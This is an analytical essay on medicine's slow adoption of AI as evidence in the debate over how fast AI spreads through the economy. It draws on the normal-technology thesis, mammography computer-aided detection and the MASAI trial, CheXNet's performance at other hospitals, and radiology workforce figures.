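# What medicine's slow uptake of AI shows about how fast AI spreads

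## What is claimed about how fast AI spreads, and why medicine is cited

Medical AI is software that does part of a clinician's work, such as reading scans, estimating which patients are about to get worse, answering questions about symptoms or drafting visit notes. For about a decade, researchers have published tests in which such software matches or beats doctors. Far fewer studies show that patients benefit, and many of the tools have spread slowly. The translation gap is the difference between good test results and demonstrated benefit to patients. In 2018, P. A. Keane and E. J. Topol coined the term "AI chasm" for much the same thing (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

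The gap also interests people outside medicine. If a program can beat doctors on a test and still take ten or twenty years to change how a hospital works, then even much more powerful AI might change the economy slowly. Others answer that the medical tools of the 2010s were narrow and brittle, and that hospitals are unusual places. To judge between these views, one needs to know what people who expect slow change are claiming and which part of the medical delay is relevant to that claim.

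### The normal-technology thesis

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The title has misled people. "Normal" here includes electricity and the internet, and they compare AI to both. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that determines its own future. They expect AI's transformative effects to arrive over decades, because those of earlier general-purpose technologies took about that long.

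They argue that a gain in AI capability changes little in the economy until it has passed through four successive stages, each with its own speed limit.

The chain starts with methods, such as language models, the general text-producing AI behind chatbots. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure progress at this stage. In slides for the World Bank that share the essay's title, Narayanan lists herding, the tendency of researchers to crowd onto whatever idea is popular, among the things that slow progress.

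Someone then has to turn the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. The right measure at this point is an uplift study, which compares people who work with the tool against people who work without it. A benchmark is inadequate because it may not resemble the job. According to the slides, AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Reliability is a further difficulty, which Narayanan (2026) discusses at length in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers. An AI agent that scores 70% may succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, and a firm can then hand it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which leaves very little a firm can hand it. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined could distinguish these two cases. Across about two years of model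 releases, the team found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Products also improve through use, and laboratory work cannot shorten the time this takes. Cotra and Narayanan discuss the example of self-driving cars in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Carmakers can't learn from failures on real roads until they happen, so they have to wait for data. Meanwhile, the public may not want to be test subjects.

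Early use, which surveys measure, begins once a product is available. It grows as fast as people learn what the tool is good for and, in risky work, satisfy themselves that it is safe.

Adaptation is the last and slowest stage. Organisations, laws and norms change around the tool, and the result shows up in economic indicators. The historical model is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning shafts and belts, and an owner who merely replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about four decades after the first power stations, once owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Narayanan said in July 2026 that this process had not really started with AI.

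In the slides, "diffusion" has a wide sense that covers both early use and adaptation. It means the spread of a technology into regular use, including the changes in work that make the technology useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that better AI will not speed up all four stages equally. In a September 2025 guide to their thesis, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they predict slow impact even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because the limits lie outside the AI system, in regulation, habits and organisations. An AI that improves its own design would not remove those limits. They conclude that neither a disappointing model release nor a breakthrough should change how convincing anyone finds their view.

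This means that the weekly news doesn't undermine the thesis, but also that the evidence has to come from something other than capabilities. The thesis includes two claims of very different strength. The first is that a long causal chain lies between a better model and a changed society. Hardly anyone denies this, and the guide acknowledges that many readers find it almost tautological. The second is that the chain takes decades to run, even for AI far better than today's. A reader can accept the first claim without accepting this bold forecast.

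Narayanan and Kapoor hedge the forecast too. They concede in a footnote to the guide that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves recursively, each generation building a better one. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" some such discontinuity arrives, though he also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The best-known opponents expect such a discontinuity, within 2 to 10 years according to the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, members of both camps explain that the AI 2027 camp expects a radically transformed world within a decade, while the normal-technology camp expects gradual year-on-year growth. Narayanan and Kapoor are not alone in foreseeing slow change.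 In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026), who writes about AI research, describes a compounding revolution that "could take a century", partly because society has more inertia now than in earlier periods of change.

### Deployment is not diffusion

The two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing deployment with adoption, which need to be measured separately. Deployment means making a capability available to users, whether or not they use it. Adoption means actual use, and measuring it requires finding out how many people use the capability, how often and for what.

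An AI company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may take much longer to start using it. According to the guide, almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. These models reason at length before they answer. Narayanan makes a similar point about work in his slides. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He converts this into a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, in effect assuming that AI saves a quarter of the time in the hours where people use it. Figures about professionals need the same care, since a survey in which most doctors report using AI may count the transcription of dictated notes.

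The distinction is sound, but the thinking-model figure is weaker evidence for the thesis than it first appears. According to the same guide, use of these models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which picks the model automatically. One product change altered a habit that had lasted nearly a year. Some apparent limits of human learning may therefore be design faults, which can be fixed quickly.

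### Why medicine

Narayanan and Kapoor analyse highly consequential tasks separately from the rest, and medicine has many of them. Malpractice liability, a professional code and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot. According to the guide, these overlapping guardrails should prevent widespread irresponsible use. Staff training and fixed ward routines also slow adoption, so most of the obstacles in the four-stage account are present in a single hospital.

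Outcomes in medicine are also unusually well measured. Hospitals record who died and who recovered, and researchers can randomly assign patients or clinics to use a tool or go without it. Researchers can therefore follow software from its first benchmark to its effect on people, which is much harder in a law office or a school.

A different medical argument, about drug development, often accompanies this one. Narayanan responds to the idea that superintelligent AI would cure cancer by saying that the hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) warn against merely identifying this bottleneck and ask whether drug testing could itself go faster, for example through simulation. How long it takes to develop a drug that AI might help discover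 is a separate question from how long a hospital takes to start using a program that reads X-rays, and evidence about one should not be treated as evidence about the other.

### Three gaps inside one

The translation gap has three parts, each with different implications for the argument about how fast AI spreads. The validity gap exists because the test did not measure what patient care requires. The adoption lag is the time between a working product and its regular use. The benefit gap is the difference between a tool being in use and patients being measurably better off.

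An invented example shows why each needs its own measurement. Imagine a program that predicts kidney failure in hospital patients.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | On old records from one hospital, the program flags nine in ten of the patients whose kidneys later failed, more than doctors manage |
| 2016 | Other hospitals try it on live patients and it catches fewer than half; the old records included blood tests that doctors had ordered because they already suspected trouble |
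| 2020 | A rebuilt version works on live patients at several hospitals, and a company starts to sell it |
| 2025 | Most hospitals use it every day |
| 2028 | A trial shows that fewer patients lose their kidneys, after hospitals give one nurse on each shift the job of answering the alerts |

The benefit comes fourteen years after the test in which AI beat doctors. The validity gap accounts for six of those years (2014 to 2020), the adoption lag for five (2020 to 2025) and the benefit gap for three (2025 to 2028). It would be a mistake to conclude that diffusion takes eleven years because AI beat doctors in 2014 and hospitals adopted it only in 2025. For the first six of those years the program was not good enough to adopt, so hospitals were right not to buy it, and their refusal is not evidence of institutional inertia. Better AI might have produced a good enough program sooner.

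When a lag is counted from a benchmark that never measured bedside ability, part of it reflects a shortfall in capability, and that part is weak evidence about diffusion. If the working version had appeared in 2015 and the other dates were unchanged, the total would still be fourteen years, but ten of them would be adoption lag, and the case would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

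In real cases, the gaps can overlap. If hospitals had rushed to install the 2014 version, a survey would have shown rapid adoption of a tool that helped nobody. The validity gap would have caused the lack of benefit, so reorganising wards would not have fixed it.

Reliability is harder to classify, and the two sides can disagree about where it belongs. Narayanan lists it among the barriers downstream of capability, together with integration into existing systems, the tacit knowledge of professions and regulation. Yet a program that fails unpredictably on one patient in ten has not been shown to work at the bedside, so by the definitions above its unreliability belongs to the validity gap. It also looks like something that better models could fix, though progress has been slow so far. The fast side can therefore fairly attribute to weak AI some of the delay that the slow side attributes to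 friction in society.

### What the numbers measure

Four statistics recur in tests of medical AI. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

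Of the four, positive predictive value is the one that a nurse feels, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. With *p* for the share of patients who are ill:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The share of a test's alarms that are right depends on how common the illness is. If a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, it flags 1,800 of the ill and 800 of the well, so 69% of its alarms are right. If only 100 of the 10,000 are ill, it flags 90 of the ill and 990 of the well, so 8% of its alarms are right. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, and the AUROC can be too. Researchers often build test sets with a high proportion of sick patients, so a model can score very well in testing and still overwhelm a ward with false alarms.

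Khan and colleagues also object that AUROC evaluates performance over all patients at once and does not represent the gains and losses of any one of them. A missed stroke and a needless second scan are very different errors for a patient. When a prediction is made can matter as much. Epic's sepsis model, hospital software that predicts a deadly reaction to infection, scored an AUROC of 0.87 over the whole hospital stay but 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, according to 2 Minute Medicine.

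### What each kind of study can show

The retrospective test ranks lowest. It runs a model on stored scans or old records for which researchers already know the outcome. It can show that the model has found a real pattern in those data, but the pattern may reflect traces of a doctor's suspicion rather than the disease. Clinicians also write records for care rather than research, as Khan and colleagues point out, so they abbreviate in their own ways and leave things out.

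External validation is a stronger test. Researchers try the model on patients from places other than those it was built on, to see whether it still performs well. The test is more convincing when they run the model on current patients and compare its predictions with what happens later. But if no clinician acts on the output, the study cannot show whether using the model would help patients.

A before-and-after study of a tool in actual use compares patients from the months before a hospital switched it on with patients from the months after. Clinicians at the University of California San Diego did this with COMPOSER, another sepsis predictor. ADLM, an association for laboratory medicine, reports that they reviewed 6,217 patients at two emergency departments and found a 17% relative fall in deaths from sepsis in hospital. Such results are useful, but other things change in a hospital over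 the same months, and the tool can distort the comparison by making staff look harder for sepsis. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients and 20 die. With the tool on, staff also diagnose 25 mild cases that would have recovered unnoticed. The same 20 people die, now out of 125, so the death rate drops from 20% to 16% even though no lives were saved, and the comparison alone can't be used to distinguish this from a real reduction in deaths.

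A randomised trial can show whether a tool caused a difference in results, because chance decides which patients, clinicians or clinics get the tool and the groups differ in little else. Such a trial ranks highest as evidence, provided that it measures something patients care about. Khan and colleagues cite a finding that only 18% of diabetes trials had an outcome important to patients, such as stroke, amputation or loss of sight, as their main measure. The rest used substitutes that could be measured sooner. Khan and colleagues also think that some software needs no trial, such as INTERNIST-1, an early program that suggested diagnoses and, in their view, replaced a doctor's search of the literature. They call trials essential for software that selects which scans a professional examines further, because an error could keep a patient from care.

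The ranking applies only to benefit. A flawless trial can show that a tool is beneficial even if nobody outside the trial uses it, so adoption has to be measured separately, by counting regular use.

### What would count for and against slow diffusion

Hospitals' slow adoption of AI is, by itself, rather weak evidence for the thesis. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2035 can also expect hospitals to have been slow to adopt the software of 2016, so the observation should not change either side's view much. Medicine is informative where the two views predict different things.

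The strongest evidence for the thesis would be a tool that had been shown to work on live patients in several hospitals, that hospitals could afford, and that still went unused for ten years or more. The evidence would be stronger still if liability, payment, staffing and routine caused the delay, and if improved versions of the tool did not shorten it. A long benefit gap would also support the thesis, meaning that doctors used a sound tool daily but patients fared no better until hospitals reorganized the work around it.

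The thesis would be weaker if, in a sector with so many safeguards, a tool went from working product to daily use by most of its possible users in two or three years. Defenders might dismiss any such case as early use, with the slow stage still to come. That reply is fair when the tool affects only minor parts of the job, but it is less convincing if the organisation of work or the health of patients changes just as fast. A delay that ended as soon as a much better model appeared would also count against the thesis, because it would mean hospitals had been waiting for more capable AI all along.

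Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan's partner in the speed-limit dialogue, described to him a scenario in which AI systems were making decisions and moving significant sums of money. According to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, he replied that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. The nearest medical equivalent would be the rapid spread of autonomous AI, which issues results without a professional's review, into decisions where a mistake can kill. An equally rapid spread of assistive AI, whose output a professional reviews before it counts, would challenge his views much less.

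## Computer aids for reading mammograms, 1998 to 2026

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes offer one to healthy women every year or two to find cancers while they are small. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, may look at images from 200 women for every cancer they find, and they miss some cancers.

Since 1998, American clinics have been able to buy software that helps radiologists read mammograms. The early software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious spots on the image, and the radiologist decides which deserve a closer look. Modern software uses deep learning, which means it learns from very large numbers of images, and it can also give a whole examination a risk score. Both are normally assistive AI. CAD spread through most of American screening within a decade without benefiting the women screened. Modern mammography AI has done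 well in a trial with more than 100,000 women but has spread unevenly.

### Seven dollars a mammogram

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, after experiments in which radiologists did better with it. In 2001, radiologists were still using CAD on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms.

Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, then began to pay extra for CAD. The payment was $7 per screening mammogram, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, and by 2010 radiologists were reading about 74% of the country's mammograms with CAD. Among Medicare patients, the share had reached 74% by 2008. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would take in another $70,000 from these payments, less the cost of the software, and its radiologists would read and bill as before.

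The best-known test of CAD in ordinary clinics covered about 430,000 screening mammograms from more than 200,000 women, taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington. Seven of the clinics began using CAD in those years, so researchers could compare their results before and after. Biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms (20%), while the rate of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000.

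That study could have missed a small gain, because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. Larger studies made this unlikely. A follow-up, summarised in NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD. Sensitivity did not change at the centres that adopted it, while the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* reports that a 2015 study compared 625,625 examinations read with and without CAD and found no improvement on any measure or in any group of women. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience with it did not explain the result.

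In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so CAD can be compared with a second human reader. Works in Progress cites a review of ten studies of CAD and seventeen of double reading. CAD did not raise the number of cancers found, and it led to 10% more recalls. A second human reader found more cancers and slightly reduced recalls. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial with 31,057 women, compared one reader using CAD with two readers. The single reader found almost as many cancers, with somewhat more recalls. CAD may therefore have had some use as a substitute for a second reader, but Medicare was paying for it as an addition to the only reader, a role in which the review found no benefit.

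### Why a warning light made readers worse

Part of the trouble was that CAD put up to four marks on an average mammogram, and radiologists had to dismiss nearly 2,000 false marks for every one that pointed to a real cancer. The experiments behind its approval were a poor guide to how CAD would perform in practice, because they used sets of images selected to include many cancers, where false marks matter less, and because readers behave differently in experiments. Works in Progress describes a study that compared 27 mammogram readers' accuracy on a test set with their accuracy on real patients and found essentially no correlation.

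CAD could also lead readers to miss cancers that it had failed to mark. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with CAD's output. Half of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers had chosen these so that CAD was wrong about half of them, an unusually large share. Another 19 readers then judged the same sets without CAD. According to Works in Progress, the readers with CAD caught barely half of the cancers, while those without it caught 68%. The difference was largest where CAD had failed to mark the cancer, and many readers seem to have assumed that an unmarked film showed no cancer.

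Alberdi and colleagues used a disproportionate number of cases that CAD got wrong, so the size of the effect they found is a poor guide to ordinary clinics, though its direction may be the same there. In the 2015 comparison, the 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD had a sensitivity of about 83% with it and 90% without it. This was a subgroup result, so it warrants some caution.

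Medicare paid separately for CAD for some fifteen years. In a 2015 commentary that The Hospitalist adapted, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, called for Medicare to withdraw coverage. By then CAD was costing Americans more than $400 million a year. Works in Progress says clinics stopped receiving the extra payment in 2018, but the billing rules suggest it ended on 1 January 2017. On that date, new mammogram codes that included CAD replaced the separate CAD codes, according to a notice from the insurer EmblemHealth (2016). The 2018 date probably reflects a delay in adopting the new code numbers. Medicare's claims system could not yet handle them, so Medicare used its old numbers until January 2018, as ICD10monitor's *Radiology question for the week of January 23, 2017* (2017) explains.

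### The MASAI trial

European screening programmes are short of radiologists, and double reading requires two of them for every woman screened, so these programmes have little need for a tool that adds marks to an image. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in southwest Sweden, tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or standard double reading without AI.

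The researchers published the results on cancers found and workload first, in Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. A commercial program called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or lower, and two read each one that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For the roughly 1% of examinations with the very highest scores, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

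The program also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more. Unlike the readers who used CAD in the 2004 experiment, the radiologists were to read the image first and switch on the marks only at the end. They could see the risk score from the start, and the researchers wanted it to influence them. Knowing the score may lead radiologists to search high-risk examinations harder and make them more reluctant to recall women over doubtful shadows on low-risk ones. The radiologists still made the final decision, and they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group.

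The trial's main question, about interval cancers, took longer to answer. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported on these in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The first five rows of the table come from Hernström and colleagues and the last three from Gommers and colleagues.

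| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that were false alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings, and they raised only seven more false alarms. These results were far better than any achieved with CAD in American clinics.

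Finding more cancers is not always beneficial, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Detecting these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet grown into the surrounding tissue. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. AI-supported reading found no more low-grade cancers in the milk ducts than standard reading did, and it found 16 triple-negative cancers, a dangerous type, compared with 6 for standard reading. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which looks the least aggressive under the microscope.

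### Cancers between screenings

Interval cancers are a better guide because screening failed to catch them and they tend to be more aggressive. Perhaps 20% to 30% of them could have been spotted on the previous mammogram, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

The rate in the AI group was 12% lower, but plausible values ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had planned to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and they narrowly did. The trial therefore showed that a programme can drop nearly half of its readings without a large rise in missed cancers, but not that AI reduces them. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel also calls the fall non-significant, though it sees a place for AI in future screening.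 The headline on ecancer overstates the result. Gommers and colleagues counted fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres in the AI group, 38 against 48, but they presented such counts only as description.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11. Counting these as misses, sensitivity is 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and very little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If most of the 76 had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Chance may have hidden part of the fall. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, or later, or never. The next round should help distinguish these possibilities, since cancers caught early in one round should be missing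 from the next.

MASAI has therefore closed most of the validity gap for this use of AI, at least in Sweden. The benefit gap is still partly open, because the trial has not shown that fewer women die or need harsh treatment. The saved readings already benefit any programme that cannot find enough radiologists. In a statement quoted by AJMC, Gommers says the results might justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload.

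### Where clinics use it in 2026

Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark have adopted AI, mainly because they lack staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Researchers in Norway, Australia and the UK are running trials. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes its use by radiologists in Germany's national programme. No figure comparable to the 74% for CAD is available for Europe or the United States, so it is uncertain how widely AI is used there.

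Eric Topol, who co-coined the term "AI chasm", argues in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* that AI for medical images, including mammograms, "is not being implemented" in the United States despite extensive research. He gives no usage figure for mammography. The closest figure is a 2024 estimate, cited by Works in Progress, that 48% of radiologists use some AI in their practice. That estimate covers every kind of scan and does not measure how often radiologists use AI.

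American clinics have reasons to hesitate that Swedish ones do not. The large saving in MASAI came from dropping the second reading, but in the United States only one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. An American clinic could save on a comparable scale only by letting AI clear some scans alone, which MASAI did not test. American clinics also have little assurance that the Swedish accuracy would carry over. Radiologists in the trial's control group recalled 1.9% of women, while those at the American centres in the CAD follow-up recalled more than 8%. MASAI also used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine, and most of its 16 radiologists were very experienced.

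If modern AI counts as computer-aided detection under the 2017 codes, a clinic that buys it earns nothing extra for using it. Hernström and colleagues say that cost-effectiveness depends on the price of the software, and in 2025 they were still working on the economic analysis. Doctors' incentives may also matter. Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, model why doctors paid per reading would welcome software that assists a reading and resist software that replaces it. With CAD, doctors still did the reading and were paid for it. Avoiding readings helps a Swedish programme that is short of radiologists, but it may reduce the income of an American practice that bills for each one.

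### Ten months is a short wait

The two tools' histories suggest that payment affects adoption more than evidence does. One tool came to be used on three-quarters of American mammograms even though it found no extra cancers. The other is supported by a large randomised trial but is not yet used as widely in the United States.

The second half of that comparison is weaker than it looks. Gommers and colleagues published MASAI's main result, on interval cancers, at the end of January 2026, and Topol complained of neglect within months. In early 2025 Hernström and colleagues knew of no other randomised trial of AI in mammography screening that was past its starting phase. Health authorities that waited for that result were being careful, and a ten-month delay since then is not evidence of inertia.

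The wait for adoption could also be counted from 2023, when an interim analysis of about 80,000 women appeared. It found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. That was already decent evidence that programmes could cut readings safely. Even from that date, the wait is about three years, and CAD was used on fewer than 5% of mammograms three years after its approval. Several European programmes went ahead with AI before the final result. There is not yet enough evidence of a long adoption lag in mammography AI. Showing one would take roughly another five years without American use, along with confirming trials from elsewhere.

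The CAD half of the comparison is better supported. Clinics bought the software, fitted it into their routines and used it on most patients without good evidence that it helped, so neither caution about evidence nor the difficulty of changing routines can have been insurmountable. The timing suggests that Medicare's payment triggered the growth, although some of it must have come from digital mammography, which spread in the same years and made CAD easier to run.

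This history gives evidence both for and against the normal-technology thesis. A payer's decision removed much of the friction, which suggests that some institutional delay comes from policy and can end quickly. But even with payment available and radiologists' income safe, CAD took about seven years to go from under 5% to 74% of Medicare patients' mammograms, and it did not change how screening was organised.

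MASAI also faced a delay that no payer could have removed. Almost five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the final result, and much of that time was spent waiting to see who would develop cancer after a clear mammogram. Better software would not have made those cancers appear any sooner, though it might have shown a larger difference with fewer women. Health authorities can also start using the software before the final result, as some in Sweden and Denmark did.

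## The 2016 forecast that radiologists would be replaced

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped invent the neural networks behind modern AI and later won a Nobel Prize for that work, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He compared the profession to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026) that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

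The economist Joshua Gans was there and found the argument compelling. Two other well-known AI researchers shared the stage with Hinton, and neither objected. Looking back, Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over image-based diagnosis from his recommendation to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the recommendation depended on many things outside it.

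Hinton has since taken back part of the forecast. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports an email in which he wrote that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists together to interpret most scans within a few years. On another occasion he said he had been off by about a factor of three (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*), which would move the end of his five-year forecast from 2021 to 2031.

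Radiology looked like the easiest profession to automate. Scans are already digital, and a radiologist can read them from another building or country. The work also resembled the image-sorting that neural networks had just become good at, such as telling a dog from a sailboat. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert at the University of California, San Francisco, says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters understood computer vision but not radiology.

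### CheXNet at other hospitals

A year after the forecast, a Stanford team seemed to confirm it. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a neural network on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then compared it with four Stanford radiologists on 420 images, looking for pneumonia. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (another name for positive predictive value) with recall (another name for sensitivity):

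F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. One of the four scored 0.442, higher than the program.

These scores are low because nobody knew which patients really had pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each reader against the labels of the other readers, one at a time. A reader would score 0.435 against another if each agreed with about 44% of the other's pneumonia diagnoses. So CheXNet agreed with the radiologists slightly more than they agreed with the rest of the group. All the readers worked from a single front view without the patient's history, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view. A radiologist in a hospital would normally have both the side view and the history.

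In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from three hospital systems. They trained one version on the NIH images, one on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and one on both. The table gives each version's AUROC on images that were not used to train it.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested on Indiana |
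|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The version trained on both hospitals' X-rays had an AUROC of 0.931 on the mixed test, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. Recognising the hospital can raise the mixed score, because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia and only about 1% of the NIH ones did. A program that gives every Mount Sinai image a high score will therefore rank most pneumonia cases above most healthy people. A network trained to identify the hospital could do so in more than 99.9% of cases, helped by clues such as the marker that technicians place to show left and right. When Zech and colleagues sorted patients by hospital alone, without looking at their lungs, the AUROC was 0.861.

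The trick didn't help at Indiana, and the score fell to 0.815. That was still the best score of the three versions there, so the extra training data may have helped, but the estimates are rough because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. In three of Zech and colleagues' five comparisons between a familiar and an unfamiliar hospital, the program did clearly worse at the unfamiliar one.

The problem is not limited to pneumonia. According to Works in Progress, a model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from another hospital. Of the AI models approved in the US in 2024 that reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist described a tool that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they make bright streaks. Much of the gap between AI's benchmark wins in the late 2010s and its use in hospitals therefore existed because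 benchmark accuracy did not reliably carry over to new hospitals, which gave hospitals good reason to wait.

### More software and more radiologists

People often use this case to answer two questions at once: whether radiologists use AI, and whether AI replaces them. The answers differ.

The supply of tools has grown quickly. By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI medical devices, 1,039 of them for radiology, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The evidence for these devices is limited. Most makers only had to show that their device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An analysis of the 1,016 authorisations up to the end of 2024 found that, among devices with clinical studies, only 2.4% had randomised data.

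Authorisation is a form of deployment, but radiologists adopted the software later. In 2020 AI had hardly entered the radiology market, and Isidro and Jha (2020) thought the biggest barrier was radiologists' fear of being slowed down. Insurers also did not pay for the software. Works in Progress cites an estimate that about 48% of American radiologists were using some AI by 2024, and in 2026 the radiologist Rishi Seth still put the share at roughly half in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. Going from very little use to about half in about four years is not slow for a hospital technology. However, in a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun to pilot or deploy AI reported a high degree of success.

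The fear of being slowed down had some basis. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford, who worked on CheXNet, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists because someone has to check every mark. Other tools save time. Lohr describes a program at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota that measures kidney volume and saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per examination. A radiologist helped to design it, and the department employs a 40-person AI team, which few hospitals could afford. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (September 2026) reported efficiency claims from new "AI-native" practices. These practices may be a cheaper way to get the same reorganisation.

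Radiologists have not been replaced. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Works in Progress, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. In March 2026 there were about 4,333 open jobs, which took an average of 130 days to fill. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Works in Progress gives an earlier figure of $520,000, which was 48% above the 2015 level, apparently not adjusted for inflation. The number of radiologists rose by about 10% in ten years, and by 55% at the Mayo Clinic.

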